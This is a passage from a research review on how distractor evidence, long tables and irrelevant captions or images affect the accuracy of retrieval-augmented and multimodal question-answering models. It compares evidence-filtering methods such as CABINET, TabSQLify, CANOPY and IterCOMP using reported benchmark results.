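| Introduction to an unrelated sentence, Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.5 (neutral) | 16.3 ("possibly related") |
| Place of an unrelated passage, LLaVA-1.5 | 0 (before the question) | about 8 (after it) |
| Amount of material beside the gold text, Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.9 (10 pairs) | 22.3 (20 pairs and web text) |
| Model reading four look-alike documents | 0.7 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 6.2 (Grok 4.3) |
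| Model reading five retrieved pages | 4.0 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 10.9 (Mistral Nemo) |
| Scoring of Qwen2.5-VL with five distractor images | 13.1 (average over option orders) | 19.3 (right in every order) |

The idea that extra evidence does more harm when it resembles the gold evidence has the most consistent support, since this happened in GSM-IC and, for GPT-5 mini, in MUDDLE. The wording and position of the added text can matter as much, but the system's designer controls these, and they are not properties of the evidence. The figures also depend on how answers are scored and which questions are included. GSM-IC started with problems that models had already solved, so its scores had more room to fall than to rise. MUDDLE started with long documents that already caused errors.

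Several of these conditions applied when Llama2 lost 14 points to a single passage in Cuconasu and colleagues' experiment. The model was small and old, the passage resembled the gold one, and the instructions limited answers to five tokens. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, the model that fell 50 points on HotpotQA was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The smallest losses mostly occur with unrelated text, careful matching or stronger models.

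Except for GSM-IC and the HotpotQA runs, these tests use questions that a single source can answer. They do not cover the case MultiModalQA was meant to represent, in which a reader combines a table row, a passage and a picture found among similar ones. Rajput and colleagues came closest by appending unrelated text to MultiModalQA questions, which lowered scores by 3.8 to 6.2 points, but unrelated text is the mildest kind of distractor.

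On questions that one source can answer, the three readers in the table of Wikipedia pages scored 32 to 48 points lower with no page than with the gold page. Adding four other pages to the gold page lowered their scores by 4 to 11 points. Losing the needed evidence was several times more harmful than receiving unneeded evidence along with it. A perfect filter that removed every unneeded page and kept the gold one could have recovered at most about 4 to 11 points for these readers.

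## Whether removing evidence raises accuracy or only shortens the input

A perfect filter would recover all the accuracy that extra evidence costs, but a real filter also discards some of the gold evidence. Its effect on accuracy is therefore a difference:

$$A(\text{after the cut}) - A(\text{before the cut}) = r - s$$

Let $r$ be the share of questions that removing evidence turns from wrong to right, and $s$ the share it turns from right to wrong. If $r - s$ is close to zero, the removal may have changed almost no answers, or it may have corrected about as many as it made wrong. Tables are a good place to look for both effects, because most questions need only a few cells and losing one of them can make the answer wrong.

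### How extra rows lead to wrong answers

The simplest cause of wrong answers is a row that looks like the right one. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to produce such rows. Its example starts with a five-row table of charitable donations and a question about the difference between two people's gifts to one cause. A program adds many rows with invented names and amounts. A language model then inserts people with almost identical names next to "Eve" and "Eli", the two donors in the question, and adds four plausible but useless columns, such as the donation method. The final table has 308 rows and seven columns, but the question still needs only two cells.

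A long table also makes it harder for a model to match a value to its header. Many systems write the column names only once, at the start of the linearised table, so the model has to work out that the fifth value in row 200 belongs to the fifth column, whose name appeared thousands of words earlier. Repeating the name before every cell, as in the Piazza rows, keeps each value next to its column name but lengthens the input. In *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of table tasks, errors in row or column position were about 18 times as common as errors caused by a table's complexity.

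Reading a whole table hurts accuracy most on arithmetic questions. To count the Australian teams that scored above 10, a reader has to check every row and keep a running total, and missing or wrongly including one row makes the answer wrong. In *TableRoute*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) gave three models whole tables and grouped the results by what the question required. The table shows accuracy in percent.

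| What the question requires | Up to 2,048 tokens | More than 6,144 tokens | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off a value | 78.5 | 68.7 | 9.8 |
| Sorting rows | 78.1 | 64.8 | 13.3 |
| Finding rows that meet a condition | 77.9 | 61.0 | 16.9 |
| Counting, adding or averaging | 74.7 | 44.9 | 29.8 |

Extra rows cause only part of this loss. A count over a long table usually covers more matching rows than a count over a short one, so the gold evidence grows too. Wang, Gan and Qi also examined 200 wrong answers on short tables and 200 on long ones. Failing to find the needed cells caused 17 percent of the errors on short tables and 26 percent on long ones. Choosing the wrong column or value was the most common error at both sizes.

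### Accuracy by table size

*CABINET* (Patnaik, Changwal and colleagues, 2024) grouped the questions in WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark over Wikipedia tables, by the number of cells in the table. OmniTab, a model trained specially for tables, answered 62.7 percent of all the questions correctly but only 28 percent of those about tables with more than 500 cells. The paper's own system, which is built on OmniTab, scored 69.1 percent on all the questions and 38 percent on those about the larger tables.

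Newer general models lose less. These are the accuracies that Wang, Gan and Qi report for readers given the whole table:

| Reader | Up to 2,048 tokens | 2,049 to 6,144 | More than 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.6 | 72.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.0 | 65.6 | 61.7 |

The long tables appear to come largely from a second dataset, so harder questions may explain part of the decline. But other studies found the same trend. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 fell steadily as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, and fastest beyond about 35,000 to 50,000. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), every kind of system did poorly on long tables and on tables with more than 20 columns. Length most affected the models that read the table directly.

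In the most recent test, *OpenTableRAG* (2026) used tables too large for any model to read whole. The system answers questions over a company's database in which the median table has 150,994 rows. With GPT-6.1 Terra or Qwen3.8-27B, it answered more than 60 percent of the questions about tables larger than that, though it did better on smaller ones. Most of its errors came from fetching the wrong table rather than from misusing the right one.

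None of these comparisons keeps the question fixed while the table grows. Patnaik and colleagues come closest, by adding rows from another table with the same number of columns. On WikiTableQuestions, OmniTab lost about 19 percent of its accuracy (roughly 12 points) and their own system lost about 11.5 percent (roughly 8 points). Rows from an unrelated table should be fairly easy to ignore, so rows that resemble the original ones might do more harm. But added rows can also change the correct answer to a question such as "how many entries are there?", which would make the loss look larger than it is.

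### Weighting cells or deleting them

One way to reduce the effect of extra rows is to leave them in the input and give them less weight. In CABINET, a scoring model reads the question and the table and assigns each token $p$ of the table a relevance $\eta_p$ between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the token's vector $e_p$ by this number before the reader processes it:

$$e'_p = \eta_p\, e_p, \qquad \eta_p = 0.7\,\eta_p^{\text{uns}} + 0.3\,\eta_p^{\text{cell}}$$

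The first part, $\eta_p^{\text{uns}}$, comes from a scorer trained together with the reader on errors in the final answers, because the relevant cells aren't labelled. For the second part, $\eta_p^{\text{cell}}$, one model writes a sentence about which rows and columns matter, such as an instruction to consider the rows where the result is a loss and note the higher score. Another model lists the cells that fit the sentence, and $\eta_p^{\text{cell}}$ is 1 for those cells and 0 for the rest. A listed cell that the scorer rates 0.9 gets a weight of 0.93. An unlisted cell rated 0.1 gets 0.07, which shrinks its vector to 7% of its length without removing it.

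Patnaik and colleagues chose weights because a reader can't recover from a bad deletion. Their ablation supports this:

| How CABINET sets the weights | Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions (%) |
|---|---|
| Listed cells only; everything else gets 0 | 37.6 |
| Learned scorer only | 65.6 |
| Both | 69.1 |

The version in the top row in effect deletes every cell that the second model did not list, and it scored 25 points below plain OmniTab. The learned scorer beat OmniTab only with added training terms that sort tokens into relevant and irrelevant groups and push their scores towards 1 and 0 respectively. Without these terms it scored 60.8 percent, slightly less than OmniTab. The successful version may therefore also come close to deleting cells, but select them more accurately.

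The other way is to delete rows and columns. *TabSQLify* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2024) does this with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. GPT-3.5 writes a query based on the question, the table's title, its column names and three example rows. Database software runs the query on the full table, and GPT-3.5 answers the question from the smaller table that results. This shrank the average table from 183 cells to 32.

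| What GPT-3.5 received | All of WikiTableQuestions (%) | Tables over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| Selected columns | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| Selected rows | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Selected rows and columns | 64.7 | 52.3 |

Some of the 12-point gain has causes other than cutting the table. The largest tables did not fit into this version of GPT-3.5, so for them "the whole table" meant only the upper part, and the query recovered rows that the model had never received. A query can also count and add, and in 58 percent of cases its result already contained the answer, so the system had done the reasoning as well as the cutting.

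Most of the remaining errors came from removing needed evidence. Nahid and Rafiei examined 100 wrong answers on WikiTableQuestions and found that the query had dropped a needed row in 56 and a needed column in 6. In only 29, GPT-3.5 had everything it needed but reasoned badly. They blame the query errors on irregular text in the cells, which a query's conditions often fail to match.

Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, criticise methods that select a smaller table in one step, because the selection often contains irrelevant or wrong rows. Their system splits the question into steps, each with at most one condition on one column, and turns each step into a query. The last query produces the answer, so no model has to read the final table. The system's accuracy was within one or two points of existing methods, so the main benefit was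 that a person can check each step.

### A lookup and a count on the same table

Removing rows from a table can help a model answer one question about it but cause a wrong answer to another. The printed extract of Ben Piazza's films has nine rows, dated 1957, 1959, 1962, 1970, 1972, 1985, 1988, 1990 and 1991. A filter might keep only the three rows that best match the question.

| Question | Rows needed | With all nine rows | With three rows |
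|---|---|---|---|
| What role did Piazza play in the 1990 film? | 1 | The reader must pick "Doctor" out of nine roles | The reader must pick it out of three |
| How many of the films came out before 1980? | 5 | The reader can count to five | The reader can count to three at most |

The first question is a lookup, which names the row it needs, and the second is an aggregate question, which depends on every row that meets a condition. The filter helps with the lookup by removing six rows the reader could mistake for the right one, but it makes a correct count impossible because it also removes rows that should be counted. A generated query with the condition "year below 1980" would keep exactly the right five rows. But if one cell read "1962 (TV)" and the software could not interpret it as a number, the query would return four rows with no sign that one was missing.

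If a filter keeps each needed row 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it keeps every needed row for 95 percent of single-row lookups, 77 percent of counts over five rows, and 36 percent of counts over 20 rows. The same calculation applies to a retriever that must find every piece of evidence for a multi-hop question.

*TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, a table of 48,213 car listings and a question about the average price of Toyotas made after 2015. Of these listings, 1,284 match. An input of 2,000 tokens can hold only some of the matching listings, and their average price may differ from the average of all 1,284. The system uses simple rules to recognise such questions, calculates the statistic over the full table and adds it to the input as one line. For lookups, it selects rows instead.

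They compared this with cruder ways of fitting a long table into the input. The 1,200 lookup questions are multiple choice, and the database questions come from a benchmark for SQL systems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the reader received | Lookups, Qwen2.5 7B | Lookups, Qwen3.5 9B | Database questions, Qwen2.5 7B | Database questions, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table's first 24,000 tokens or so | 66.2 | 84.1 | 17.4 | 23.4 |
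| 2,000 tokens of rows chosen by shared words | 71.0 | 80.2 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| 2,000 tokens of rows chosen by similar vectors | 54.3 | 59.7 | 13.8 | 20.1 |
| Bolourani and colleagues' selection | 75.9 | 87.8 | 34.5 | 41.8 |

On lookups, choosing rows by shared words raised the weaker model's score by 4.8 points and lowered the newer model's by 3.9. Choosing rows by vector similarity lowered their scores by 11.9 and 24.4 points, respectively, although the input was just as short. On the database questions, either method changed the score by less than four points, while supplying calculated statistics added 17 or 18 points to the score with the truncated table. Cutting the input to 2,000 tokens therefore did not consistently raise or lower accuracy.

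Table length also affects whether removing evidence helps. Wang, Gan and Qi ran their system with one method at a time, reading either the whole table or a reduced one, and averaged the scores over GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Reducing the table lowered the score from 75.2 to 73.8 percent on WikiTableQuestions, where most tables are short, and raised it from 41.0 to 61.3 percent on WTQ-L, where most are long. Their full system chooses between the methods by estimating, for each model, the table size at which accuracy drops clearly below its level on short tables. This limit was between 4,096 and 4,608 tokens for lookups and lower for questions that need sorting or calculation.

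### CANOPY: each item as a tree

Most work on evidence compression deals with one kind of source at a time. *CANOPY* (Yun, Kim and Han, 2026) applies one rule to passages, tables and videos. It first turns each retrieved item into a tree whose root is the whole item. Each branch covers half of what its parent covers, and the leaves are single sentences in a passage, single rows in a table and 30-second segments in a video. Every part of a table keeps the column headers, and images stay whole.

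An encoder turns the question and each part into vectors, and a part's score is the cosine between its vector and the question's. The system starts at the root and compares each part with its halves. If one or both halves score at least as high as the parent, it keeps only those halves and repeats the comparison inside them. If neither does, it keeps the parent whole. No one sets a threshold or a number of sentences to keep.

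Yun and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores for a four-sentence item. The whole item scores 0.50, its first half 0.80 and its second half 0.70.

1. Both halves beat 0.50, so the system looks inside both.
2. The sentences of the first half score 0.79 and 0.10. Neither reaches 0.80, so the system keeps the half whole, including the sentence that scores 0.10.
3. The sentences of the second half score 0.90 and 0.20. The system keeps the one that beats 0.70 and drops the other.

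Three sentences remain. A filter that ranked each sentence separately would have dropped the sentence scored 0.10 first, but the neighbouring sentence may be unclear without it, for instance if the dropped sentence names the person referred to as "he" in the neighbouring one.

An ordinary encoder was poor at these comparisons, so the researchers trained it on 4,162 questions whose gold evidence they could locate. It learned to score parts that contain gold evidence above their parents and parts without it below. On test questions, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 36.9 to 58.5 percent. A decision counts as wrong if even one half is misplaced.

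The rule would fail on aggregate questions, for the reason the Piazza count shows. So when the results include a table, a language model reads only the question and labels it "aggregate" or "lookup", and all tables retrieved for an aggregate question stay whole. The model's instructions are to choose "aggregate" when in doubt, because wrongly choosing it only adds tokens, while wrongly choosing "lookup" can remove the row with the answer.

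A second language-model step, called the critic, checks the gathered evidence to find what the search missed. It writes down what the evidence establishes and answers the question if it can. Otherwise, it names one missing fact and writes a search query for it. The system searches again and cuts the new items in the same way, for at most three rounds.

One of the researchers' example questions is in what year the sport of David Douillet, a UNESCO Champion for Sport, was invented. The first search found a table that links Douillet to judo, and CANOPY kept three of its 13 rows. The results didn't include the year judo was invented, so the critic asked, "When was judo invented?" The next search found a passage on judo, and CANOPY kept two of its eight sentences, including the one with the right answer, 1882. A plain system that read the first results in full answered 1964.

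### What the cut and the extra searches each contributed

Yun and colleagues removed the two components separately, using Qwen3-VL-8B as the reader and retrieving ten items per search. Scores are exact match except on LVBench, which has multiple-choice questions about long videos. OTT-QA questions combine a table with text.

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | OTT-QA | MultiModalQA | LVBench |
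|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.7 | 49.6 | 27.7 | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Without cutting | 38.5 | 49.2 | 27.7 | 46.0 | 34.6 |
| Without further searches | 37.7 | 39.5 | 12.8 | 39.2 | 33.6 |
| Without either | 38.2 | 38.9 | 12.9 | 40.1 | 34.4 |
| Tokens saved by cutting (%) | 14.7 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 27.7 |

Cutting evidence changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.2 points, all within the range of chance. Dropping the further searches lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on HotpotQA and 14.9 on OTT-QA, the two benchmarks built around multi-hop questions. Cutting evidence reduced tokens by 28 percent for video, but only by about 14 or 15 percent for text, tables and pictures.

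CANOPY also loses some gold evidence, keeping on average only 79.4 percent of the gold sentences, rows and segments in the items it was allowed to cut, and 84.1 percent on MultiModalQA. Accuracy did not fall, possibly because removing surplus text helped about as much as losing gold evidence hurt. A simpler explanation is that many of the lost parts were unnecessary, because another item stated the same fact or the reader already knew it. The reported scores can't settle this, since they don't show how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

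CANOPY never discards an item completely, because its rule always keeps either a parent or at least one of its halves. Part of every irrelevant passage therefore stays in the input, usually the part that most resembles the question. The ablation tests the removal of unneeded parts within items, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing whole hard negatives.

A further experiment skipped the search and gave the reader the gold items directly. On OTT-QA, CANOPY removed 27.5 percent of the tokens, and F1 fell from 70.5 to 67.8. On LVBench, it removed 40 percent, and accuracy stayed level at 56.4 percent, against 56.2 with the whole video segments. Giving the reader only the spans that annotators had marked as evidence lowered LVBench accuracy to 53.0 percent. The surrounding material apparently helps, perhaps because a short clip doesn't show who is who. However, the loss compared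 with whole segments is 16 of 500 questions, about as large a difference as chance can produce here.

On MultiModalQA, too, removing evidence did not raise accuracy. The reader answered 23.1 percent of questions correctly with no evidence, 40.1 percent with one plain search and 45.1 percent with the full system. When the full system kept all the evidence it retrieved, the figure was 46.0 percent. Retrieving 5, 10 or 20 items per round gave 44.0, 45.1 and 44.0 percent, so accuracy barely changed as the evidence grew from 1,106 to 4,064 tokens.

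These scores are lower than the 76.4 percent that Rajput and colleagues reached, but on a different task. MultiModalQA normally supplies the gold evidence with each question, whereas CANOPY had to find it among 33 million items, of which only 57,000 were images. Yun and colleagues also tested on 1,000 questions from the development set, and their reader had no training in the benchmark's style of answer, which matters for exact match. The low scores mostly reflect the search, so they can't show how well CANOPY would handle a single table and ten paragraphs.

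### IterCOMP: cutting inside a fixed set of documents

In *IterCOMP*, Yun and Kim (2026) used three benchmarks that supply 10 or 20 documents with every multi-hop question, always including the gold documents, so search plays no part. The system splits the documents into sentences, scores each against the question by meaning and shared words, and keeps roughly the top 10 or 15 percent, depending on the benchmark. A language model judges whether these sentences are enough to answer the question. If not, it writes a follow-up question, and the system selects sentences that match it from the same documents. This can happen up to five times.

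The reader, Llama 3 8B, then receives only the chosen sentences. The table gives exact match.

| What the reader received | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 9.7 | 24.1 | 31.6 |
| Gold documents only | 21.5 | 36.6 | 41.4 |
| Sentences chosen by IterCOMP | 16.7 | 27.4 | 37.7 |
| Share of the text that IterCOMP kept (%) | 14 | 37 | 19 |

The difference between the top two rows is the paired difference for multi-hop questions, which few of the earlier paired tests covered. This reader scored 10 to 13 points lower with the unneeded documents. The tests did not control for length or position, so the drop includes the effects of both. IterCOMP recovered about 60 percent of the loss on MuSiQue and HotpotQA and 27 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

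When the researchers cut evidence without the loop of follow-up questions, the score on MuSiQue fell to 8.5, below the 9.7 that the reader got from all the documents. A single pass can drop the evidence for later steps, as the filter did with the photograph of Keke Palmer. Of the six older compression methods in the main comparison, four did worse than no compression on MuSiQue, and all six did worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Cutting harder, by keeping only the top 5 percent of sentences at each step, also lowered F1.

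The judge also makes mistakes, but most are harmless. In a preliminary test, Yun and Kim gave GPT-4o either complete or incomplete evidence for MuSiQue questions. It recognised incomplete evidence in 97.8 percent of cases and complete evidence in 74.0 percent. Mistaking complete evidence for incomplete leads to an unnecessary extra round, while the rarer opposite mistake ends the search too soon.

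IterCOMP and CANOPY both pair cutting with a model that generates questions about missing information, but cutting raised accuracy only in IterCOMP. IterCOMP discarded 81 to 86 percent of the text on two of its benchmarks and could drop whole documents, while CANOPY discarded about 15 percent and kept part of every retrieved item. IterCOMP's reader, Llama 3 8B, is older than CANOPY's, Qwen3-VL-8B, and may be more prone to errors caused by irrelevant text. Some of IterCOMP's gain may come from its follow-up questions, which work out the intermediate steps before the reader starts. Zhang and colleagues' system also split the question while it removed text, so their results have the same ambiguity.

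### What each view can claim

Results on long tables and on IterCOMP's fixed sets of documents, where search error plays no part, support the view that extra evidence misleads the model. The CANOPY result does not necessarily contradict this view. If resemblance is what makes a distractor harmful, trimming the distractor to its most similar sentence should not be expected to help, and the right test would be to remove the whole item, which Yun and colleagues did not do. The CANOPY result does rule out a large benefit from trimming unneeded text inside items, at least for the reader model it tested and for inputs of a few thousand tokens.

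The clearest single comparison supports the view that missing evidence matters more. In that experiment, further searches added 10 to 15 points on the multi-hop benchmarks, while cutting evidence added about nothing. This view also explains the cases where cutting fails. A query that drops a row, or a filter that makes only one pass, can leave out needed evidence just as a poor retriever does, and the reader model can't recover it. IterCOMP limits this view, because the gold documents were always present in its experiments and the other documents still lowered the reader model's scores by 9.8 to 12.5 points.

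An experiment by Bolourani and colleagues gives the strongest support to the view that the reader is at fault. The input already held every row that the answer depended on, but adding calculated statistics still raised accuracy by up to 40.0 points. Missing evidence cannot explain a gain of this size. The reader often failed to work out the answer from the rows it had.

Whether removing evidence raises accuracy also depends on the model that reads the input. On the long tables of WTQ-L, Wang, Gan and Qi report that Qwen2.5 answered 34.0 percent of the questions correctly from the whole table, Llama 3.3 answered 40.2 percent and GPT-4o mini 55.5 percent. GPT-4o mini reached 58.1 percent when it reasoned step by step over the whole table, but 54.7 percent with DATER, an established method that cuts the table down first.

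## Whether stronger models are still misled

Filtering will matter less as models improve if better models ignore surplus material by themselves, as GPT-4o mini's results on long tables suggest. Luo and colleagues found hints of this in MUDDLE, where look-alike documents made GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 perform worse but hardly affected Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence is uneven because the most careful tests use open models with eight billion parameters or fewer, while tests of the newest models are less controlled.

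### Questions that only the picture can answer

Zhou and colleagues built MoGround so that a changed answer could have only one explanation. Each question comes with a picture and a caption, and only one of the two contains the answer. They built the picture questions in three steps:

1. A language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, sees a picture with its caption and writes a four-option question that the caption should not answer.
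2. The same model then answers the question from the picture alone, from the caption alone, and from both.
3. The question stays only if the answer is right with the picture, right with both, and wrong with the caption alone.

One question asks the colour of a flag in a painting, but the caption describes scenes from Greek mythology and never mentions the flag. The check also covered questions that could be answered only from the caption, and it removed 74.5 percent of 14,373 candidates.

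A model's single wrong answer when given the caption is weak evidence that the caption lacks the answer, especially when the same model wrote the question and is also the judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the other model repeat the check on 240 questions, and it agreed on 94 percent. Two people also examined 250 questions and found that the single-source property held for about 97 percent.

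The table gives the results for the seven open models. As before, the distraction rate covers only the questions that a model got right from the picture alone. In a control, filler text of the same length replaced the caption.

| Model | Right from the picture alone (%) | Distraction rate, real caption (%) | Distraction rate, filler (%) | Net change in accuracy with the caption (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
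| InternVL3 8B | 88 | 3.4 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87 | 5.4 | 3.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 82 | 6.4 | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 78 | 5.9 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 71 | 9.1 | 4.0 | −3.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 68 | 10.8 | 4.8 | −2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46 | 13.6 | 6.9 | −1.0 |

The real caption did the most harm in all seven models. On average it changed 7.8 percent of the right answers, compared with 5.8 percent for another picture's caption, 5.6 percent for the real caption with its words shuffled and 3.6 percent for filler. The harm therefore depends on the content of the added text as well as its length, and a caption about the same scene does more harm than one about a different scene. But filler still changed nearly half as many answers on average as the real caption.

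The last column complicates the claim that weak models are harmed most. LLaVA-1.5 has the highest distraction rate but the smallest net loss, because the caption made 128 of its correct answers wrong and corrected 107 others.

### Accuracy from one source and distraction

Across the seven models, the rate falls as accuracy from the right source rises. Zhou and colleagues fitted one line to 70 combinations of model, subject area and source, with both quantities in percent:

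$$\text{distraction rate} \approx 27 - 0.26 \times \text{accuracy from that source alone}$$

The line predicts a distraction rate of 15 percent for a model that answers 46 percent of questions correctly from the picture, and 4 percent for one that answers 88 percent correctly. Both are close to the measured rates. The correlation between accuracy and distraction rate is −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect line. When the researchers shrank the pictures to make them harder to read, each model's distraction rate rose as its accuracy fell, so differences in training between models cannot explain the whole relation. The number of parameters barely predicted the distraction rate, but the models ranged only from two to eight billion parameters.

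On a harder set, which used school reading passages for the text questions, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B were also misled more often when answering from the type of input they handle worse. LLaVA-1.5 is weaker at those passages than at the pictures. An irrelevant picture changed 8.8 percent of its right answers from text, and an irrelevant caption changed 5.3 percent of its right answers from pictures. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which is slightly better with text, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8 percent.

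Zhou and colleagues explain this through the model's margin, which is the gap, before the caption is added, between the logits of the right option and the highest-scoring wrong one. A small margin predicted well which answers the caption would change. Guessing may explain part of the relation. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest among four options, a score of 46 percent means it knows about 28 percent and guesses another 18 percent correctly. Lucky guesses would then make up about two fifths of its right answers, compared with one in twenty for a model that scores 88 percent. A guess has a small margin, so almost any added text can change it.

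Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, were tested only on the hardest part of MoGround, in which a person wrote captions meant to mislead the model. In one example, the question asks which colour only one hat in a shop has. The picture shows that it is red, but the caption lists only white, blue, green, beige and black.

Gemini answered 87 percent of these questions correctly from the picture and had a distraction rate of 9.1 percent. Claude answered 95 percent correctly and had a rate of 11.7 percent. The seven open models averaged 75 percent correct and a distraction rate of 27.4 percent, but their rates varied widely. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B were both at 11.3 percent, about the same as the two commercial models. There were only 63 picture questions, so the commercial rates represent five lost answers for Gemini and seven for Claude. Their true rates could plausibly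 be between about 4 and 22 percent.

### Training a model to doubt the caption

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to train a small set of added weights on 2,050 MoGround questions. For picture questions, the training removes the caption half the time and otherwise shows either the real caption or a false one that supports a wrong option, with equal probability. Text questions always keep both sources, and a KL term holds the model's answers to them close to the original ones, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore captions altogether. The researchers add the new weights at half strength because full strength damaged other abilities.

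The table compares this with two changes to the prompt. The figures are distraction rates in percent, averaged over the seven models.

| Remedy | MoGround test questions | Tempting captions | Captions found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 27.4 | 2.6 |
| Telling the model that the caption may be irrelevant | 8.3 | 29.9 | 2.9 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 12.0 | 31.8 | 4.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues' training | 3.7 | 13.6 | 1.9 |

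The training cut the rate by 51, 47 and 29 percent on the three sets. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 0.1 points on average. Overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points on the first set and 4.7 on the second, but by only 0.6 on the third, where distraction was already rare.

The gains were uneven. Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved by only 4 percent on the tempting captions, though it was one of the better models. Doubting captions also has a drawback. In LLaVA-NeXT, the share of correct text answers that an irrelevant picture made wrong rose from 3.0 to 5.4 percent.

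All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, except for a check that the training still helped when models wrote free answers. No MoGround question needs both the picture and the text, so the benchmark does not cover the combined questions that Talmor and colleagues built MultiModalQA to test. A model trained to rely less on one source might do worse on those.

### Models that reason at length

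Step-by-step reasoning made distraction worse in the small models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Those models had no special training in reasoning, and the researchers limited them to 256 tokens. Newer models write much longer reasoning before they answer, which could let them notice that a detail is irrelevant or give them more chances to use it.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested this with Distract-Bench, a set of 506 pictures from mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, each with an added detail that is true and plausible but irrelevant to the question. In one example, the task is to find the area of a triangle joining the centres of three circles, and the added detail is a red 30-degree angle inside the largest circle. A solver who mistakes it for an angle of the triangle gets 5 instead of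 6.

People designed 100 such additions as patterns for the rest. GPT-5.5 then wrote editing instructions for the other pictures, an image generator carried them out, and experts checked every result. The table gives percentages for some of the ten models. The last two columns show how often a model's output mentioned the added detail.

| Model | Original picture | Edited picture | Points lost | Mentions in right answers | Mentions in wrong answers |
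|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 33.8 |
| MMR1, a reasoning version of it | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 27.3 | 44.0 |
| OpenVLThinker, another | 82.2 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 21.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 | 32.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 53.4 |

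All six reasoning models lost more accuracy to distractors than the models they came from. Ordinary image damage, such as blur or noise, did not produce this gap, so reasoning training seems to make a model more vulnerable specifically to meaningful distractors. The differences are modest, since 1.2 points is 6 questions and 4.0 points is 20. A model's generation mattered at least as much as reasoning training. Qwen3-VL lost less than Qwen2.5-VL even with long reasoning, and GPT-5 lost about half as much as GPT-4o.

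Sun and colleagues conclude that distractors enter the written reasoning and lead it to wrong answers. The added detail does appear far more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and almost six times as often for GPT-5. But a model that is stuck on a problem may also list everything it sees, and Qwen3-VL mentioned the detail in 35 percent of its right answers, so a mention alone doesn't show that the detail caused the error. The additions were also bright red by default, and a red label on an exam figure normally marks something important.

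In studies of text, distractors have both lengthened and shortened models' reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors that resembled the question made models reason for longer and answer less accurately, though making the distractors longer did not lengthen the reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write much shorter reasoning when irrelevant material surrounds a problem than when they see the problem alone. Both findings can be true if models reason more when the added material looks useful and less when it is plainly unrelated.

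### Search agents on the open web

A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, opens pages and decides when to stop, so it chooses its own extra evidence. In *MERRIN*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on 162 questions that people wrote to require a picture, video, audio recording or table from the open web. The questions don't hint at which type they require, and most lead searches to incomplete or conflicting pages.

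Ten models averaged 22.3 percent across all search methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 40.1 percent when it had tools for opening pages and watching videos, compared with 24.7 percent without search. The open-weight Qwen3 models gained 6.5 points from the same tools, while the commercial models gained 16.4. Wang, Wan and colleagues attribute this gap partly to irrelevant evidence, which they believe makes the Qwen3 models stop too early with a wrong answer.

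Wang, Wan and colleagues report that the more capable agents failed in a different way, by continuing to search. Google's Deep Research agent ran out of time on 33.1 percent of the questions. Gemini Pro models with built-in search exceeded the limit on tool calls on 12.7 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the smaller Flash models and 0.4 percent for the Lite model. The researchers say conflicting and loosely related pages keep the agents from settling on an answer. However, built-in search generally could not process video or audio, so some of these agents may have kept looking because they could not access the evidence they needed.

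One experiment separates the search from the reading. It supplied Gemini 3.1 Pro with the gold sources in stages:

| What the agent received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Open web search | 40.1 |
| Web search, with the gold links added to every list of results | 43.4 |
| The gold links only | 45.5 |
| The gold material placed directly in the input | 47.7 |

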